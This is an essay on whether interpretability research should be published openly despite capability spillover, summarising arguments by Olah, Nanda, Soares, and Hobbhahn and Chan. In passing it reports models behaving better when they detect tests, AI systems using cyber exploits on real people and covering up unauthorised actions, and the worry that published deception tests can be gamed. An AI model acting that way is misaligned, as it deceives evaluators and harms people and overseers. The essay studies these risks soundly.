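# Whether to publish interpretability research openly despite possible capabilities spillover

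## What interpretability research is and why publishing it is disputed

Interpretability research is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT are neural networks. Most interpretability researchers hope their work will make AI safer, and they usually publish it for anyone to read, in papers, code, websites and forum posts. Because people who want to build more powerful AI systems can read it too, researchers concerned with AI safety have disagreed, most openly between 2019 and 2023, over whether all of it should be public.

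Interpretability research exists because nobody writes a neural network's parameters by hand. Engineers choose an architecture, meaning the operations the network performs and how they connect, and a training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the parameters towards values that give better outputs. Chris Olah, who did much to found the field and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes him in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that researchers can read every parameter and every activation (the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a prompt). However, they don't know what the numbers mean. Mechanistic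 interpretability, the branch at the centre of the publication debate, tries to find the internal parts and algorithms responsible for what the network does.

In one finding that Amodei describes, Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step rather than a memorised association between the two cities. A pattern of activity that stands for "Dallas" triggers a pattern that stands for "Texas", a word that isn't in the question, and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin". Researchers call each such pattern a feature and a connected group of them a circuit. They can also turn a feature up or down to see what changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

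Findings like this still cover only a small part of any model. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is known as superposition, so most single neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. To separate these concepts, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which search for features, combinations of neurons that each have one clear meaning. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and Amodei suspects that even a small model has a billion or more.

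### What the research is for now

Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup that would reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive before a company released the model. A cruder method has already proved useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025, it measured a 0% rate of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend. That rate was too low to trust, because the model had become much better at distinguishing tests from real use and behaved well in the tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real conversation, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. The measured rate rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

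Monitoring a model after release has to be cheap, since a check as expensive as running Gemini itself would double Google's bill. The usual tool is a probe, a simple statistical classifier that detects one kind of information in the model's activations. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when a user tricks a model into helping with a harmful request, the activations often still indicate that the request is harmful, so a probe can catch requests the model failed to refuse. He added that attackers had so far had little chance to practise against probes. Interpretability also helps developers find the cause of a fault before they try to correct it. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was merely confused.

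None of these uses requires a complete account of the network, which is one reason Google DeepMind's team changed its aims. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks and had turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a proxy task (a measurable stand-in that researchers can study on today's models), and tries the simplest methods first. One such task is to make a model that is being tested behave as if it were not.

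The team changed direction largely because it was disappointed with its work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he had learned little from the first half of 2024. Testing the technique on practical tasks quickly gave clearer results. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but plain probes and subtraction did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or alter. The team described full reverse engineering as one bet among several and did not say that others should abandon it.

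Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to check. Not everyone accepts this retreat. In a 26,000-word post in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that neural networks are more orderly than they look and that researchers have been misreading them. His main example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats, which he now thinks detects a V shape common to the two. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than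 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America report.

This disagreement matters for publication because a general account of how networks compute might greatly help someone designing a stronger model, while a probe that flags harmful requests is of little use to them.

### How a finding can spill over

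Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. Capabilities spillover occurs when safety research helps people make AI systems more powerful.

Direct spillover occurs when a finding suggests a better architecture or training method. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of attention, the operation through which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. Researchers noticed oddities in it, such as "attention sinks", positions that receive a large share of the attention regardless of what the text there means, and Potts credits this line of study with "numerous fundamental improvements". He counts informal, intuitive analysis as interpretability, so someone who reserved the word for the structured methods described above would credit the field with less. Direct spillover can also be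 intentional. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes training models better and running them more efficiently among the field's goals, alongside monitoring and control.

A suspected case of direct spillover made the publication question urgent. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote a post on what the field should publish after some people in AI safety worried on Twitter that interpretability findings had led to H3, a new language-model architecture.

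Indirect spillover works through people. A striking result may draw talented newcomers into AI, some of whom end up building stronger models, or it may improve engineers' general understanding of networks without suggesting any particular improvement. This is much harder to trace than direct spillover. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), one participant took the heavy use of Olah's articles in university courses as a sign that they make people better engineers. Another replied that lecturers choose them because they are interesting and well presented. Neither had much data, and they discussed odds for a bet on whether any of Olah's pieces would make a top-ten reading list compiled by good engineers.

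Even the direction of the indirect effect is uncertain. A commenter at the University of Melbourne, whose colleagues publish many ordinary machine-learning papers, thought that drawing such researchers into interpretability would be progress, since they were going to publish something anyway. Interest from the leading companies is also ambiguous. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026). OpenAI could use a better understanding of networks to supervise its models, to make them more capable, or both.

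### Doing, publishing and promoting

People who argue about "publishing" are often arguing about different decisions. The first is whether to do a piece of research at all, and the two camps disagree about this less than they seem to. Nate Soares warned in 2023 that interpretability findings could speed up dangerous AI, but he supports the research itself. Nanda, who wants the field to be large and open, thinks the choice of research matters more than the rules for publishing it. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he writes that most work that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper of MIT says much the same in that post.

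Whether to publish a finished result and how hard to promote it are separate decisions. One commenter who thought too much interpretability research was being published said that by "publish" he also meant raising awareness through a company's Twitter account. He admired Anthropic's work on the circuits inside language models but thought releasing it had probably done harm. He preferred invitation-only workshops, which would recruit people without broadcasting to everybody. Someone replied that interpretability researchers, if anything, reach too few people outside their own circle. Both could consistently favour putting a paper online with no publicity, so a good part of their disagreement is about promotion.

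### A worked example

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models. Some hypothetical figures illustrate how publication might affect that race. Suppose that safety needs 10 more years of interpretability work and that dangerous AI is 8 years away, so the work finishes 2 years too late. Now suppose that open publication shortens the work by 20%, because more people join in and build on each other's results, and that spillover brings dangerous AI closer by 2%. The work then takes 8 years and dangerous AI arrives after 7.84 years, so the work finishes about two months too late.

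If publishing shortens the safety work by a fraction *a* and the time to dangerous AI by a fraction *b*, it narrows the gap whenever 10*a* is greater than 8*b*, or equivalently when *b* is less than 1.25*a*. If *a* is 20%, the break-even value of *b* is 25%.

| Case | Safety work shortened by | Time to dangerous AI shortened by | Safety ready after (years) | Dangerous AI after (years) | Safety late by (years) |
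|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 0% | 0% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Large benefit, small spillover | 20% | 2% | 8 | 7.84 | 0.16 |
| Break-even | 20% | 25% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Small benefit, small spillover | 1% | 2% | 9.9 | 7.84 | 2.06 |

Most of the dispute over publication is about how large *a* and *b* are. A defender of openness in the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing must help relative progress. On this view, an extra hundred interpretability researchers would raise *a* a lot, while the published papers would barely raise *b*. A critic in the same thread guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by something like 10%. That effect is large but would not settle the matter alone. Research that runs 10% faster covers 8 years' worth of progress in about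 7.3, and publishing would still help on balance if it shortened the safety work by more than about 7%. The critic therefore needs a low estimate of *a* as well as a high estimate of *b*.

Another commenter held that the understanding needed to control a network is roughly the understanding needed to improve it, so the two can't be separated much: "it's all one tech tree". Yet if publishing shortened both periods by the same percentage, the gap between them would still shrink, since 20% of ten years is more than 20% of eight. This argument therefore counts against publishing only if publishing clearly helps capabilities more than it helps control.

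The model simplifies in three ways. First, it treats both dates as fixed. If they were, a delay of two months would be as much a failure as a delay of two years. Narrowing the gap helps only because nobody knows the dates, so a smaller expected delay means a better chance of being on time. Second, it applies one pair of percentages to everything the field publishes. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few publishing decisions to account for most of the impact, so a favourable average could hide one disastrous paper. Third, it assumes that safety will be ready on a particular day, and there may be no such day. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

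The arithmetic also doesn't account for what kind of AI arrives. Olah argued in 2019 that systems built from an understanding of why they work would be safer than systems found by trial and error, even if that understanding also sped up AI development. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quotes a writer who posts as 1a3orn and would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant that everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. Someone replied in that thread that people can assemble well-understood parts into a system that nobody understands.

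## The case for open publication: Olah, Nanda and Anthropic

Chris Olah's defence of interpretability research dates from 2019, when he led an interpretability team called Clarity at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote it up in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him, and warned that the account was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah commented underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description", though he credited many of the ideas to colleagues and to friends at other institutions.

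### Deliberate design and automated search

Hubinger thinks this research probably speeds up capabilities. Olah agrees that this is a drawback but is willing to bet that the benefits are larger. He bases this bet on a comparison between two ways of building AI. In 2019 researchers mostly worked by trial and error, testing many techniques against standard benchmarks and keeping whatever scored best. Neural architecture search automated part of that work by generating and testing network layouts. Olah hoped the field would move to deliberate design, in which researchers find out why a model works and use that knowledge to build the next one.

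If deliberate design turns out to beat automated search, AI will become more powerful sooner, but researchers will also understand the systems they build, including how those systems fail. Olah expects this to help safety a great deal. If automated search stays ahead, interpretability won't give anyone a better way to build models, so it will cause little speed-up, and safety researchers can still use it to audit models before release. So if Olah is right, interpretability will speed up AI substantially only if it also helps safety a great deal.

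Part of the benefit he had in mind was a change in what engineers find acceptable. He compared AI to bridge-building. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to fear from a bigger one. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when another engineer skips that analysis.

This argument is about the effects of doing the research, and Hubinger doesn't discuss whether particular results should stay private. Publication matters because the benefit depends on researchers across the field changing how they work. Olah wanted to win over existing machine-learning researchers and recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists. He had founded an online journal, Distill, partly so that explaining models would count towards an academic career. Very little of this could happen if the research stayed inside a few organisations.

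In the comments, Olah called trial and error and neural architecture search "formidable competitors" and said that interpretability would need a lot of progress to rival them. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it had any effect on capabilities. He wrote that he would be "a bit more cautious" about this kind of argument if interpretability were already speeding up capabilities.

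Deliberate design now also competes with AI systems that help with AI research in general. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much such systems were speeding up Anthropic's research. The more these systems achieve by trial and error, the harder it is for deliberate design to compete. By Olah's reasoning, that makes interpretability less likely to speed up capabilities, but it also makes the shift to well-understood systems less likely, which leaves auditing and similar uses as the main benefit. However, AI agents could also increase spillover, because they can test with little effort ideas from interpretability papers that no human engineer would have bothered to try.

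### The danger of partial understanding

Olah's argument assumes that deliberate design either wins or loses. A commenter named Raemon asked about an intermediate case. Perhaps AI systems that nobody understands can never reach general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs can reach it without being reliable enough to be safe, which would make some understanding more dangerous than none.

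Hubinger doubted the premise because evolution produced general intelligence without any understanding, and similarly blind methods were already working well in AI. He also preferred to compare the possible routes to advanced AI. Interpretability opens routes that are easier to make safe, and if one of them is also the fastest, even developers who care only about speed will take it.

Rohin Shah, another participant, disagreed. He argued that in almost every branch of science and engineering, people make useful things by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately. The direct effect of understanding AI better, in his view, is that people more often build AI that does what they want. Raemon's danger arises only if there is a zone in which people can build powerful systems but not safe ones, and if the field has not yet reached it. Shah gives an effect less weight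 the more assumptions it needs. He added that if Raemon were right, researchers would reach the dangerous zone before they had solved the problem, and could only race through it or work in secret until they knew how to build safe systems. Shah took this as a sign that something was wrong with the objection, but working in secret is close to what supporters of closed research want.

Shah's reply makes Raemon's scenario seem less likely but doesn't rule it out, and he conceded that his view would be a poor guide if AI progress came in a sudden jump. Elsewhere in the thread, Steven Byrnes and Olah discussed a more ordinary way that interpretability could advance capabilities. Byrnes distinguished understanding a particular trained model, which he thought was great for safety, from understanding why an architecture or training method works, which he thought did a lot for capabilities and little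 for safety. Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of understanding to lead to the second. Most experiments show only whether the model's error went up or down, which is one or two bits of information, and looking inside the model could reveal far more. For example, in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so someone who wanted the model to handle curvature better might add neurons there.

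That would still be trial and error, but better guided, and it could produce a stronger model that people mostly don't understand. Olah's two cases leave this possibility out. The hint didn't help much in 2019, though. Olah said that while his team was working out where extra neurons might help, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

In the same comment, Olah said he had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted to learn from it how to improve their models, and he concluded that the field would grow much faster once that was possible. This is a problem for anyone who publishes in order to recruit, because the papers most likely to win over mainstream researchers are also among the most likely to advance capabilities.

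### Races and "safety knowledge"

By 2021 Olah had left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, which trains large models. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Rob Wiblin asked him whether Anthropic's work on large models might bring more dangerous ones closer, so Olah's answer bears only indirectly on interpretability papers.

He had a lot of sympathy for the concern. His main reply was that large models were coming anyway and differed in kind from small ones. Some of the largest, for example, gave false answers to questions they demonstrably could answer. Safety researchers who rely on other people's models work with ones perhaps one to three years behind, and he thought playing catch-up was "a losing game". He also argued that if large models turned out to be inherently dangerous, only people studying them could gather evidence strong enough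 to justify a dramatic slowdown.

Olah feared races, in which organisations cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. He didn't regard progress in capabilities as harmful in itself. How a company behaves can affect a race more than how much of its effort goes into large models, and he thought people underrated the effect of marketing. A flashy demo can do much more than a dry technical result to persuade an organisation to invest huge sums in AI.

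For interpretability, this suggests publishing papers freely and being more careful about publicity. Most of the papers are too dry to attract much publicity. Even the popular version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge mainly showed that researchers could steer a model, which gives a rival little reason to train a bigger one.

Anthropic planned from the beginning to share only some of its research. Later in the interview, when Wiblin asked how Anthropic might earn money, Olah said it planned to share its safety work because it wanted to help people build safe models and didn't want to "hoard safety knowledge". Soon afterwards he said the company urgently needed a security expert because some of its research was relevant to capabilities and he didn't want anyone to be able to take it.

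### Nanda's view in 2023 and 2025

Neel Nanda's case for openness starts from how hard it is to predict harm. In his 2023 statement, he considered "do no harm" too high a standard because the large field he hoped for would include academics who were excited about making AI more powerful. He did worry about results that help capabilities directly, and he suggested asking whether a result would help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. But he thought researchers would end up paralysed if they tried to foresee every advance that someone might later build on their insights. He still wanted researchers to give some thought to whether to publish, but he cared more about which projects they chose and about a culture that valued understanding above benchmark scores.

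Nanda's bluntest advice was for newcomers, who he said worry far too much about capabilities spillover. A first project without a mentor probably won't produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough in capabilities. That is sensible, but it doesn't help established teams, whose results are most likely to matter. For them, Nanda weighed the benefits against the risks. He thought work on superposition, for instance, might help capabilities, but he considered it one of the field's biggest open problems and well worth the risk. He believed that interpretability had so far done little for either safety or capabilities because researchers weren't yet good at it, and that if it succeeded it would help both.

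By September 2025 Nanda had gone further. He told 80,000 Hours that if safety work doesn't advance capabilities a bit, it is probably bad safety work. He argued that safety research aims for a model that does what people want, and customers will pay for that. Invented facts and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, are safety problems that also make a product worse. He would be suspicious of a safety technique with no path to being useful, except for evaluations, which reduce risk in a different way. His test is whether work helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general, and he said work that advanced both a lot "might be excellent".

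Wiblin objected that if safety work makes products better, companies will pay for it anyway. Nanda replied that companies do try to fix problems once they appear, but in a hurry and with whatever method is already proven. Usually they add training examples that correct the behaviour. He thinks this wouldn't work for deception, so he wants researchers to have other methods ready before companies need them.

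In 2023, Nanda mostly treated a boost to capabilities as a downside worth accepting. Two years later, he saw some boost as a sign that a safety technique was useful. In the meantime he had moved away from full reverse engineering, which Wiblin summarises as a shift from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". His team had also begun developing techniques for Google DeepMind's products, where a method has to be usable to succeed. The newer test is easier to apply to this kind of work because it is much easier to predict what a monitor for harmful requests will do than what someone will do with a general theory of neural networks.

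The 2025 argument is about which work to do and doesn't settle whether to publish it. A company could develop a technique that passes Nanda's test, use it in its own models and keep it secret. The reason to publish is that other companies' models may also be dangerous, and those companies can't adopt a method they don't know about. Publishing would also give them whatever commercial advantage the method brings.

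### Tools that improve with use

The writer 1a3orn, who would accept somewhat faster capabilities progress in return for models that everyone can look inside, also argues that interpretability benefits from openness because it depends partly on software, which improves as thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. Free libraries for building neural networks, such as PyTorch, developed this way. In 1a3orn's view, people who underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy picture interpretability as a theoretical subject that might be solved by one great insight, which a small group could conceivably find in private.

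Recent work at Anthropic shows the process on a small scale. In 2026 its interpretability team published the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise. A post on the forum LessWrong described a variant, the R-lens, that made the readings more faithful in a model's early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) then presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, incorporating that improvement. The J++ lens also sorts the model's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each and learns how to weight them. In practice, the weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed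 the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, and it can directly replace the original.

A private group could perhaps have made these improvements too, so the example shows that open tools improve, but not how much faster they improve than private ones. Some faults appear only when people put a method to practical use. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that academic papers often don't check how frequently a monitor for harmful requests goes off during normal use, which is crucial for a company with many customers. But a company can learn that from its own product without publishing anything. Secrecy would most hurt people outside the big companies, such as university researchers and small safety groups, who would have to build every tool themselves.

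### What Anthropic publishes and withholds

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In late 2025 the site's index included full papers, short updates and links to related work elsewhere. One paper was about whether language models have some awareness of their own internal states, and one link led to a project that trained models to answer questions about their own activations.

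The team also releases unfinished work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023) presented "developing ideas", including minor points the team would probably never turn into a paper. The team was still publishing updates more than three years later, and asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code, the finished lenses and an interactive demonstration alongside the J++ lens.

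Anthropic still publishes only part of its work, sharing a great deal about its methods and selected findings about its models. The demonstration uses Qwen, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, so outsiders can try its methods on other models but can't repeat its experiments inside Claude. They also can't tell which results the team has held back.

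The team's new priorities give it another reason to publish. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. He sees a growing need to investigate the causes and explain them clearly to the public, and his team has put significant effort into doing so. Researchers could investigate the causes privately, but they would have to publish to explain them to the public.

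Anthropic is far more guarded about research that could make AI more powerful. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of that report and extensive other non-public data in return for the right to redact non-public information from whatever METR published. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

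Critics of open interpretability research argue for keeping results private because publishing can speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently accepts that this can happen but doesn't think it rules out publishing most of its interpretability papers. The company is in a good position to judge and has strong commercial reasons not to help competitors, so its willingness to publish is some evidence that the papers don't help them much. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because outsiders see only the papers Anthropic chose to release.

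The redacted material also mattered for safety. People outside Anthropic need to know how fast AI is speeding up AI research to judge how dangerous the situation is, and the answer is open to dispute. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic held back much of the information that was relevant to both safety and capabilities. An interpretability finding that also showed how to build a much stronger model would raise the same conflict, and Olah's promise not to hoard safety knowledge doesn't settle what the company would do with the finding.

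## The case for holding some results back

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, would want researchers to keep such a finding private. In *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous* (2023), he calls interpretability some of the best research that many people can do step by step to improve humanity's chances. He asks researchers to keep their work private only to the extent that it could significantly advance the most capable AI systems.

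His position depends on timing. In 2023 he guessed that the field wasn't close to insights of that kind, and that secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. But he expected a field successful enough to matter for safety to start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and he thought researchers would have to begin working privately before then. He would like to see a closed network of people from several organisations who share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

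Soares grants that withholding results slows research. He also grants that open publication could in principle bring dangerous AI closer and still improve the odds of a good outcome, though he suspects it doesn't. He thinks it matters much more that people who work directly on capabilities stop publishing, and that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with them. He leaves it to the researchers to weigh the tradeoff, and mainly wants to keep it acceptable to say that the tradeoff exists.

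Soares gives no test for when the field should stop publishing openly. One reader suggested that researchers "go dark once it feels like you're really getting somewhere". This relies on researchers noticing in time, and by the time they do, the papers that brought them close would already be public.

### Why a harmless record may not last

Soares's forecast makes sense if the safety value of interpretability and its spillover rise together. A contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, identified only as Lucius, makes this case. He thinks interpretability has failed to improve capabilities because it is still very bad. He also thinks that to align a model properly and detect deception, researchers would probably have to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by hand in C, without any training algorithm to set the parameters.

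People who could do that would know which parts of a language model's design matter and why. Lucius sees little sign that current architectures are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow, because engineers found them mostly through guesswork. He therefore expects this understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. Hobbhahn and Chan also think it likely that usefulness for capabilities is proportional to usefulness for safety, so the lack of spillover so far may only show that interpretability is not yet advanced enough to be useful for either.

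A commenter on Soares's post, crediting a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, suggested that the record might change because testing changes to models costs more as the models grow. Capabilities researchers may therefore start looking for ideas elsewhere, and interpretability is an obvious place. AI agents have since taken over much of the work of running these experiments, but each experiment still uses expensive computing time.

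This argument is hard to test, because interpretability would have a harmless record so far whether it will never help capabilities or just hasn't matured. The best evidence against the argument would be methods that clearly help safety and do little for capabilities, and some now exist. Probes that flag harmful requests require far less understanding than Lucius describes, as did the subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 act less as if it were being tested. Lucius could answer that such tools are too shallow to rule out deception in a powerful model, and Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. The argument for withholding results is therefore much stronger for attempts at full understanding than for the practical tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now favour.

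One can also treat the link between understanding models and improving them as a reason to seek improvements rather than avoid them. In 2025 Potts urged interpretability researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. If many of them take his advice, spillover will become one of the field's aims, and researchers will much more often have to decide whether to publish.

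### Who gains from a good paper

James Payor, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, admired Anthropic's work on circuits but thought that releasing it had probably done harm. He expected a widely read paper to help capabilities research more than interpretability, because improving models seems easier than understanding them and capabilities research has more people, attention and money. He mentioned Hyena, an architecture partly inspired by what the components of transformers (the networks behind today's language models) can do.

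Payor also argued that the understanding gained from interpretability doesn't last. It gives people some "slack", which capabilities researchers use up by designing or scaling up more complicated networks, until nobody understands the newest models again. He was also wary of publishing to win prestige, which he called "drinking from a poisoned well", because capabilities researchers will give the most prestige to work that helps them. Almost all the leading researchers Olah asked wanted interpretability to help them improve their models, which supports Payor's point about prestige.

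Defenders of openness reply that the same papers draw talented people into interpretability, and that a small field gains more from each paper than a big one does. Suppose that 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and that a paper makes interpretability researchers 5% more productive and capabilities researchers 0.1% more productive. The paper adds the equivalent of 5 researchers to interpretability and 10 to capabilities. If the aim is for interpretability to reach its goal before capabilities does, the percentages are the better measure and the paper helps, though Payor could point to the larger absolute gain for capabilities. The danger is the rare paper that makes capabilities researchers 10% more productive, which would help capabilities as much as a hundred ordinary papers.

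One defender compared the problem to nuclear physics, saying that a physicist who suspects a particular result could lead to a bomb should perhaps keep it quiet, but that withholding work because it might vaguely help someone build a bomb achieves nothing. A critic answered that the scientists who worked on nuclear fission weren't trying to make weapons either.

The commenters also argued about whether an interpretability team at a frontier model company can work independently of its employer's commercial aims. One noted that Anthropic had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities, and guessed that its interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights the rest of the company could use. Another thought that the team chose its own research and that the company influenced it mostly through hiring and culture. A reply described a subtler pressure on researchers to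 impress their colleagues, who are most excited by work related to improving models.

One person linked to a comment by Olah as a sign that Anthropic's interpretability team cared about the risk. A critic replied that Olah had said only that Anthropic doesn't seek capability advances for their own sake but wants some benefit from them, such as insight into safety or a better competitive position. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now develops techniques for products, so commercial usefulness is openly part of its job. That commercial aim is less worrying when a team builds monitors than when it studies how models work in general.

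### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan try to keep most of the benefits of openness while avoiding the worst spillover. They begin with the reasons to publish. Making AI safe is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work. Newcomers can't read documents that circulate only among insiders, and academics need publications for their careers. Public papers also bring outsiders into the field and attract criticism, and researchers check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore favor publishing unless it advances capabilities more than safety.

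They then consider how a finding could lead to a stronger model. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it work better, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might also inspire capabilities researchers, and two papers had already cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will follow again. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, for example by showing engineers whether a model has learned a concept yet.

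Hobbhahn and Chan give less weight to some other risks. If researchers publish all their tests for deception, companies may train models to pass those tests without making them honest, so it helps to keep some unpublished. They also worried that future models would browse the internet and read about how researchers examine them, which today's models can do.

Deciding whether to publish is hard mainly because a few findings matter far more than the rest. A breakthrough on superposition, for instance, could let researchers see much more of what a language model computes, but it could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computing power. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about whether a major one is safe. The risk also depends heavily on the form the breakthrough takes. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a sparse coding scheme (sparse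 autoencoders are one example) was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers.

They also point out that publishing comes in degrees. A researcher can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum (where an unusually large share of readers care about safety), put a paper on a preprint server, or submit it to a major conference. Each step reaches more people, and a smaller share of them care about safety. Promotion on Twitter can also take a forum post beyond its usual readers, as when a post by Nanda spread widely among academics after a thread about it went viral.

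Hobbhahn and Chan recommend differential publishing, which means showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing work with low potential widely. They consider general insights the riskiest, because they can change how people design or train every model. They see less risk in probes and very little in one more circuit of a familiar kind. They advise researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior and lean towards caution, because nobody can take a result back once it is on the internet. They think private sharing can work because most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small group of researchers.

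### A hypothetical finding

Suppose a team discovers that when a language model reads a long document, 5% of its attention heads (the components that move information between parts of the text) make nearly all the connections between distant passages. Safety researchers could watch those heads to see which passage led a model to take an action. But an engineer could also replace the other 95% with something simpler, which might greatly reduce the computation needed to process long documents.

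The team first asks how general the finding is. It holds in every model they try, so it could change how people design architectures, and using it to build a stronger model would take little further work. Next they ask who needs to know. Perhaps 30 researchers at four organisations build monitors of this kind, and a private document would serve them as well as a paper. The team send the document to the few of these researchers they trust most, ask two senior colleagues for advice and do not publish the finding.

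Hobbhahn and Chan don't explain when a result like this should become more public. The obvious way to measure the risk is to build the cheaper model and test it, but that is capabilities research, and if it succeeds, the team will have a more dangerous result than it started with. If the cheaper model fails, the team can publish with more confidence, although a larger version might still work. The team could instead publish only the monitor and say nothing about the other heads, but a good engineer who sees that it watches just 5% of the heads may guess the rest.

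### Whether to do risky work at all

Stephen Casper thinks that work too risky to publish is often better not done, because people can misuse or copy it, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results. This is good advice when the danger is visible from the start, but the team in the example discovered the danger only afterwards.

It also conflicts with what Lucius believes. If the understanding needed to align a model also makes it possible to build a stronger one, avoiding dangerous work means giving up on that approach to safety. Casper is less convinced that the same understanding does both. In most of the examples he knew of in 2023, making a network more interpretable made it perform worse, and he thought it might be especially important to publish those techniques. He also doubted that mechanistic interpretability would matter much to engineers, for safety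 or for capabilities. He was more concerned about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers and was already "changing the world".

Shovelain and McKernon (2023), in *The Risk-Reward Tradeoff of Interpretability Research*, argue that learning what an AI system values is much safer than learning how it plans, because engineers could use the second kind of knowledge to improve its planning. They advise researchers to choose safer topics or share results only with selected people. One of their main examples of the danger is Chinchilla, a DeepMind project that found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. DeepMind found this balance by training many models and comparing them, without examining their internal workings, so the example is weak evidence that interpretability research is dangerous.

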